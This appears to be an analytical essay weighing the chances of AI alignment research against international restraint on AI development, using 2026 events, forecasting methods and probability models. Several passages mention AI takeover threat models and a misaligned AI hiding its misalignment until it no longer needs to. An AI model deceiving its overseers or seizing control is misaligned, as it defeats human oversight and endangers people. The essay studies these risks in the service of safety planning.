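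Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, is more alarmed. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said in November that AI systems might be able to take over within 6–12 months. He wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, moved from technical work to politics earlier than most. It spent most of its first two decades on the theory of how to build safe AI. In 2020 it said that its main research programme of the previous few years had largely failed. In January 2024 its head, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would come before research. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and wanted governments to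 agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

MIRI's change of course is the opposite of what asymmetric optimism predicts. The people who had worked on the technical problem longest concluded that it was less tractable than an international agreement. They thought both routes would probably fail, but they were encouraged by how seriously the public took the danger in 2023. The change does not show that they were right, since a group whose research has failed may be too pessimistic about other people's research.

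Sutskever's position has changed too, at least in emphasis. He led the four-year plan with Leike in 2023, and in July 2026 he supported *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to slow automated AI research deliberately. This suggests that many engineers do not dismiss coordination. But the employees asked for the option to slow down and did not estimate how likely governments are to agree. Their statement also can't show what the employees who didn't sign it think.

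Surveys cover a wider range of people, but neither of the two below compares forecasts about alignment with forecasts about international restraint. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively. He did not ask about treaties or pauses.

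*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, most of whom do not specialise in safety. Of those asked about the alignment problem, 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Of those asked about speed, about 35% would have felt more optimistic about the future if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years, and about 38% if it progressed faster. The answers about speed show which pace researchers preferred, not whether they thought anyone could bring it about. Neither survey asked the same people to estimate both the chance of solving alignment and the chance of reaching an agreement, so neither can test for asymmetric optimism.

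### What people expected of a pause

Anyone who doubted that the first prominent call for an AI pause would work was right. In March 2023 an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, but none of the leading laboratories stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company less than four months later.

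Amodei said in a 2025 interview that stopping AI was "just not possible", because rival countries would continue and trillions of dollars of investment worked against even modest restrictions. In April 2026, Grace took the other side in *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026). She pointed out that Amodei, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among the people who seemed trapped in the race. All four had said that AI was very dangerous, and they were rich, powerful and good at getting things done. She asked what exactly would stop them if they decided together to pause, and why they could not bring in China's leader.

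Within months there was some evidence for Grace's view. In June Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, provided that the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that he did not think the proposal was genuine and that Amodei wanted to continue "full speed ahead". After the agents' attack in July, Altman said OpenAI had paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the other three men on Grace's list publicly supported him the same day (Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026).

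A forecast that these four would never back a slowdown would have been wrong within six months. But publicly supporting a slowdown is much easier than pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great and he believes that people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that things can go well.

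Amodei's beliefs look more like asymmetric optimism than anyone else's in this debate. He is a scientist who is hopeful about the engineering but thinks a full stop is infeasible. Yet he also proposes that companies and then governments slow down together, so he is not pessimistic about every kind of coordination. His company would also lose a great deal from a pause, which makes it hard to separate his forecast from his interests.

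### One company's delay

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Anthropic wanted to improve its security and alignment first, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment.

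*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial". By his account, the gap between one American company and the next is usually a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese companies seldom exceeds 6–12 months. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later models. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

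The AI Futures Project used a computer model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would achieve. The table gives Lifland's median results.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
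| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months later and 3.5–5 months later |

A six-week delay therefore postpones the danger by only about 5–7% of the delay's length, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that during a wait, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

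Even the 126 days in their title is only about a third of a year, well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for. The estimates are very uncertain, and they all come from one model, so they are not independent. But even if the true effect of the six-week delay were five times the estimate, it would be only about two weeks, so the conclusion that a short delay by one company changes little would still hold.

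Amodei may nevertheless be right that the delay was substantial for Anthropic. A company can lose much of its lead in six weeks, even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. That is a reason for companies to slow down together. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes one way to do this. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant work and the other developers are told, so they can pause too. They resume only when adequate safety measures are in place. Anthropic's delay, by contrast, did not bind any other company. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly criticized an earlier slowdown, saying that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

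### National laws and talks between states

A government can force every company in its territory to slow down, which no company can do. According to Parekh, the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026, then restricted OpenAI's. These actions limited who could use the models but did not necessarily stop the companies from developing new ones. Still, they show that a government can act quickly against leading AI companies when it wants to.

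Passing a law usually takes longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that Casar now hopes the next Congress will pass a narrower bill banning AI that builds better AI. The original bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January.

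On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an accord might make companies more careful without slowing them down.

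When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as "short on breakthroughs" and notes that Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements.

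The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that the United States had tightened export limits on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that trade and technology disputes remained unresolved. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's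 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The table compares these steps by who takes part and whether they slow AI development.

| Step in 2026 | Who takes part | Slows AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | One company | Yes, by a few days |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Not directly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Everyone under American law, if it passed | Yes, but it is not law |
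| US-China incident channel and dialogue | Two governments | No |
| US-China statement on military AI | Two governments | No, it concerns how armies use AI |

None of these yet amounts to international restraint on AI development. A 2023 prediction that no treaty would limit it by the end of 2026 will almost certainly be right, but a prediction that the two governments would refuse even to discuss superintelligence would have been wrong.

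### The case for pessimism about restraint

Three obstacles make an agreement look unlikely: rivalry, the difficulty of checking compliance, and money.

If the United States slows down and China does not, China may catch up. Slowing down early could also use up a lead that would be more valuable later, when AI is more dangerous and a few extra months of safety work might matter most. Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. China's Fudan University describes a proposal for laboratories in several countries to pause together, on the grounds that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

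One reply is that the United States does not need China's agreement to begin. The essay *America First* argues that only one country can now produce a frontier model, so that country might be able to slow progress alone. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, also suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. Acting alone works only while the lead lasts. If Amodei is right that the lead is rarely more than 6–12 months, it could allow a short slowdown but not the many years that Lifland thinks alignment needs.

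Lifland would therefore pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to. Xi's public support for coordination makes the attempt look more worthwhile, but it is weak evidence of what China would sign. A government can publicly support control of a weapon while expecting its rival to refuse, as happened with the Baruch Plan.

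Verification is hard for a different reason. Inspectors can't easily see whether a laboratory has found a better training method or is secretly using a new model to design the next one. Anthropic mentioned the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under that treaty, and each side's inspectors could check on the other by counting missiles.

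Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company, with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to do this. The method can work for companies that cooperate, but China and the United States would each have to admit evaluators whom the other trusts. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research to rules that depend on judging whether a model is safe. Such limits may be easier to check, since the chips are physical objects in large data centres, but inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing.

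The last obstacle is profit. David Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the AI industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. An article on the blog Continuations replies that a slowdown would be good for every AI company, because customers are years away from making full use of existing models and the cost of building better ones keeps rising. Companies could earn more from their existing models if they all stopped racing, but none can risk stopping first.

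If that is right, companies should welcome a rule that binds all of them, and the public support from four of their leaders is consistent with this. But the argument applies less well to a company that sells equipment to the competitors. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke against a slowdown two days before the four leaders endorsed one.

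## Turning the record into starting probabilities

Few AI forecasts have been tested, so someone choosing between alignment research and work on international restraint has to use older cases to set a prior, the probability they hold before looking closely at the evidence about AI itself. Turning past errors into a prior takes several steps, and reasonable people could choose different numbers at each one. The probabilities for AI in the calculations below are illustrative unless a named person gave them.

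### Reference-class forecasting

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' estimates of how long the job would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. When somebody then asked how similar teams had done, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years to produce a curriculum that schools rarely used. The project's delay ratio was between 3.2 and 5.3.

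Reference-class forecasting turns the question put to the expert into a method. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the forecaster picks a group of similar past projects, works out how widely their results varied, moves the new project's estimate towards the group's average, and widens the range of likely outcomes to match the group's. For a new railway, Flyvbjerg's data imply adding 40% to the first cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% for a 90% chance.

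*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found generally positive but mixed results. The method improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey but not for a very large Danish public project. In a study of 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects, it screened out some bad dams but also rejected some worth building, and overall it did not improve the projects' economic performance. A few studies found that the original estimates were too pessimistic. Correcting for optimism can therefore do harm by leading people to abandon a good project.

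The hardest step is choosing the group. Dan Lovallo and Kahneman, quoted in *The outside view*, said this "involves both art and science". A broad group such as "all large technical projects" contains many cases but mixes very different projects, while a narrow one may contain almost none. No fusion power station has been finished, so one paper that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed recommends using other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Alignment has the same difficulty, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence.

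### What alignment and restraint resemble

Alignment is like fusion in that researchers have worked towards it for decades without a working example of the final product. As with software, though, they can change a model and test it again quickly, whereas a fusion team may wait years for its next machine. Neither comparison covers the danger that a clever, misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

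A forecaster who can't choose between two groups can give each a weight. Suppose that 15% of projects like fusion succeed by their deadline and 80% of projects like software do. Someone who gives fusion four times as much weight as software gets 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 80% = 28%. Reversing the weights gives 67%. Forecasters can't determine the right weights from the historical record, so two people who agree about every past case could still disagree widely about alignment.

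There are fewer cases for restraint, and the definition of success matters more. AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies make the most advanced products, and it resembles the atomic bomb in that one side might gain a decisive advantage by cheating. A third possible model is the comprehensive test ban, a treaty that never came into force but that governments have mostly obeyed. A forecaster might give the Baruch Plan a weight of 7, the test ban 2 and the ozone treaty 1. The weighted success rate is then 10% if only a treaty in force counts as success, and 30% if governments mostly holding back is enough.

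These probabilities also depend on the deadline. If something has the same chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, a formula that Tetlock and colleagues use to test whether forecasters understand how risk builds up. A 2% yearly chance of an agreement becomes 18% over ten years but only 4% over two. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, about two years away. The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but a frightening accident could make one year much more favourable to an agreement than the ten before it.

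### Correcting stated beliefs by their odds

One can also start from an expert's own probabilities, rather than a group of cases, and correct them for past errors. For example, an engineer might give alignment a 60% chance and restraint a 10% chance. If asymmetric optimism is true, the first figure is too high and the second too low.

Correcting the odds is safer than correcting the percentages. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Doubling or halving them always gives a probability between 0% and 100%, whereas subtracting a fixed number of percentage points could give a negative probability, and doubling 60% would give 120%.

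| | Alignment | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance | 60% | 10% |
| Stated odds | 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 | 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 |
| Correction | Halve the odds | Double the odds |
| Corrected odds | 0.75 | 0.222 |
| Corrected chance | 0.75/1.75 = 43% | 0.222/1.222 = 18% |

The correction halves the gap between the two, from 50 percentage points to 25, but alignment still looks much likelier to succeed. If the engineer has misjudged both odds by the same factor k, restraint becomes the likelier of the two only when its corrected odds, 0.111 × k, exceed alignment's, 1.5/k. That requires k² above 13.5, so k must be above about 3.7. Both chances are 29% at that threshold. The threshold depends on the engineer's stated chances, and would fall to about 1.9 if the figure for restraint were 30% instead of 10%.

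Past forecasts give some idea of how large the factor could be. If Kahn and Wiener meant an average probability of 85% for their 100 innovations, of which about 45 arrived, their odds were too high by a factor of about 7, one of the worst records available. In the scored forecasts of nuclear proliferation, the generalists gave the candidate countries an average chance of about 18% of openly getting the bomb within 25 years, and 12% of the countries did. The generalists' odds were too high by a factor of about 1.6, which means they were too pessimistic about restraint.

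Applying both factors to the imaginary engineer's estimates gives 18% for alignment and 15% for restraint, so alignment still looks slightly more likely even with this combination. The combination also treats the worst technical record as typical. Experts on wind power and AI progress were too pessimistic about technology, and a correction based on their forecasts would raise the engineer's 60%.

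The engineer may also have corrected the figures already. Cantarelli and colleagues warn that planners who expect others to raise their cost estimates may start with lower ones to compensate. An alignment researcher who knows about fusion's missed dates might already have lowered their estimate from 75% to 60%. If so, halving the odds again would count the same evidence twice.

### How little a few cases prove

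Suppose a historian finds four well-documented forecasts, and three of them erred in the direction that asymmetric optimism predicts. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because if errors in either direction were equally likely, at least three out of four would go the predicted way 5 times in 16, or 31% of the time.

The historian can learn more by estimating s, the share of all such errors that go in the predicted direction. Before seeing any cases, the historian might treat every value of s from 0 to 1 as equally plausible (a uniform prior). The probability of three errors in the predicted direction and one in the other is proportional to s³ × (1 − s), so values of s that make this product larger become more plausible. The average value of s, weighted by plausibility, is then (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67, and there is a 95% probability that s lies between about 0.28 and 0.95.

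Four cases are therefore compatible with almost any view, including that experts usually err the other way. With 30 out of 40, the same calculation would give a mean of 0.74 and a range of about 0.60 to 0.86, which would be good evidence that experts err more often in one direction, provided the 40 cases were independent. Ten forecasts of fusion by people who had read one another's work would be much weaker evidence than ten forecasts about different technologies.

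### Correcting for cases chosen by their outcome

The historian's four cases may also be well known because of how they turned out. According to Open Philanthropy's review, this is true of most examples in arguments about long-range forecasting. A forecaster who can estimate how this selection worked can correct for it.

Suppose governments seriously considered 100 agreements, of which 20 succeeded and 80 failed. Historians wrote about 15 of the successes and 15 of the failures. A reader who counts the cases in their books will find a success rate of 50%. But historians covered 15/20 of the successes and only 15/80 of the failures, so a success was four times as likely to be written about. Dividing the observed odds of 1 by 4 gives odds of 0.25, which correspond to the true success rate of 20%.

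The same correction applies to the example of four forecasts. An expert who called a treaty hopeless shortly before governments signed it is more memorable than one who was slightly too hopeful about an obscure treaty. If errors in the predicted direction are three times as likely to reach the historian, the historian should expect three out of four recorded errors to be in that direction even when errors are evenly balanced. Allowing for this lowers the mean estimate of s from 0.67 to about 0.53.

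That weakens the odds correction too. If the engineer's odds are wrong by a factor of two, but the error has only a 53% chance of going the predicted way, alignment's corrected chance is 0.53 × 43% + 0.47 × 75% = 58%, and restraint's is 0.53 × 18% + 0.47 × 5% = 12%. These are close to the engineer's original 60% and 10%.

Nobody knows whether the selection factor is three, and it may differ between treaties and inventions. A better approach is to avoid selection bias when choosing the cases. Cantarelli and colleagues describe advice to identify a large pool of past projects first, then choose among them by criteria fixed in advance. For treaties, that could mean listing every arms control proposal that a government formally made in a given period, including the dull ones, before checking what became of them.

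### Chance of success and value of extra work

Even perfect estimates of the two probabilities would not be enough to decide where the next researcher or dollar should go, because that depends on tractability and on what each kind of success would achieve. For example, an agreement to slow AI down is useful largely because it gives alignment researchers more time.

A simple model needs three probabilities. Let r be the chance of effective restraint, a the chance that alignment succeeds without it, and b the chance that alignment succeeds with it. The total chance of success is (1 − r)a + rb. With the fully corrected figures of 0.18 for r and 0.43 for a, and with 0.70 for b, the total is 0.82 × 0.43 + 0.18 × 0.70, or about 0.48.

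Adding 0.05 to r raises the total by 0.05 × (b − a) = 0.0135, because restraint helps only by raising the chance of alignment from a to b. Adding 0.05 to a raises the total by 0.05 × (1 − r) = 0.041, because better alignment methods help whenever there is no agreement. If those methods also raise b by 0.05, the total rises by 0.05. The table shows how the comparison changes with b when better methods raise only a.

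| Chance of alignment with restraint (b) | Total chance of success | Gain from adding 0.05 to r | Gain from adding 0.05 to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.0035 | 0.041 |
| 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.0135 | 0.041 |
| 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.0285 | 0.041 |

With these values of r and a, raising a adds more to the total than raising r by the same amount, even if restraint guarantees success. But equal improvements may not cost the same. Suppose b is 0.70 and $100 million could add either 0.01 to a or 0.05 to r. Spending it on alignment would raise the total by 0.0082, while spending it on restraint would raise it by 0.0135. Restraint would be the better investment, though its chance of success is less than half that of alignment. At this value of b, that holds whenever a given sum adds more than three times as much to r as it would to a.

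The historical record can help estimate r and a, but it gives very little information about those costs. Amodei argues that the risk from building AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In the model, that means treating r and a as quantities that work can change.

### How much difference restraint would make

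The value of b depends on the form of restraint. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days, which suggests that such a rule would leave b close to a. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would probably take an international agreement, but he reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. If that view is right, a could be high without an international agreement, and adding one would help less.

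Kokotajlo has given figures that roughly fit the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends, but does not predict, a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group puts the chance of something like the plan happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen, which would make b about 0.85. He also thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues, so a would be below 0.5. With r at 0.12 and a at 0.40, adding 0.05 to a is worth about twice as much as adding 0.05 to r. Giving priority to restraint would then make sense if the same effort could raise r at least twice as much as a.

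Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates a wider range, from a 7% risk of AI takeover with strong international cooperation and ten years of safety work to 75% with almost no effort. If those were the only two possibilities, b − a would be 0.68, and equal additions to r and a would be worth nearly the same when r is 0.18. But companies could do serious safety work without a treaty, so much of that difference would not be due to restraint. Greenblatt recommends focusing on plans that depend on people inside AI companies.

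The 70% for b may also need correcting, because it is partly a forecast about alignment. If it came from the same hopeful engineer, halving its odds gives 54%, only 11 percentage points above the corrected a. Adding a percentage point to a would then be worth about seven times as much as adding one to r, compared with nine times before any corrections, when a was 60%, r was 10% and b was 70%. So even if asymmetric optimism is true, correcting for it consistently might hardly change the comparison, because an engineer who is too hopeful about alignment may also be too hopeful about what alignment researchers would do with more time. This applies less to an agreement that keeps the most dangerous systems unbuilt for as long as alignment remains unsolved, as Kokotajlo's plan would allow.

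### If alignment has no second try

Fusion researchers could fail for decades and keep trying. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that people may get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, because a failure could leave nobody able to repair it. A method with a 10% chance of working each time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries. A starting probability based on past projects that had many tries will therefore be too high for a problem that allows only one.

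Yudkowsky's example is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA's engineers designed to accept new software by radio from Earth. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. A plan to correct a superintelligence after switching it on could fail the same way if the fault affects the means of correcting it.

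The essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* points out that any failure people never want to happen has to be avoided on the first try. Someone drinking from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be wrong about whether it contains a deadly poison, but this isn't a problem because poison is so unlikely. What matters is how sure people can be beforehand, and they can learn from weaker systems. Paul Christiano, in a passage quoted in the comments on *Irretrievability*, accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the need to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn from earlier ones. Yudkowsky replies in that essay that earlier experience helps but may not carry over. France used lessons from the First World War to prepare for a second German invasion, but still fell in 1940.

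If Yudkowsky is right, a is lower than the record of ordinary engineering suggests, but b could be much higher than a. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he was not claiming any of the problems he listed were impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries. A ten-year pause would provide neither, but it would allow many more experiments on systems too weak to be dangerous.

### When the two routes affect each other

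The model also treats the chance of an agreement as unrelated to how hard alignment is, but clear evidence that alignment is failing might frighten governments into acting. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, a is 0.16 and b is 0.60. If it is easy, a is 0.70 and b is 0.80. The averages are still 0.43 and 0.70. If governments have a 30% chance of agreeing when alignment is hard and a 6% chance when it is easy, the overall chance of success is 50%. If those two chances are swapped, it is 46%. The average chance of an agreement is 18% in both cases.

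Engineering can also make an agreement more likely, and some of the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* asks for are technical. Kokotajlo's team thinks verification is feasible, partly because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The team estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Building this hardware is technical work that raises r, so dividing a budget between "technical" and "coordination" work would misclassify some of the most useful projects.

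### When there is no good precedent

Flyvbjerg grants that past cases may fail to predict an outcome more extreme than any of them, and that suitable cases are harder to find for unfamiliar technology. Critics reviewed by Cantarelli and colleagues also argue that statistics on old projects cannot capture dangers nobody has thought of. These problems apply to superintelligence because no earlier invention could do its own research, and no earlier treaty had to restrain such an invention.

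But planners routinely insist that their project is unlike any other, which Flyvbjerg calls uniqueness bias. Kahneman's colleagues ignored the comparison with earlier curriculum teams, though they had no reason to think they were better. Even people who stress how unusual AI is rely on broad comparisons. When the interviewer asked why researchers could not solve alignment in a few months, Kokotajlo answered, "Most things take more than three months." If AI really has no useful precedent, that is a reason to use a much wider range, perhaps 20–80% for alignment, but not to trust the engineer's original 60%.
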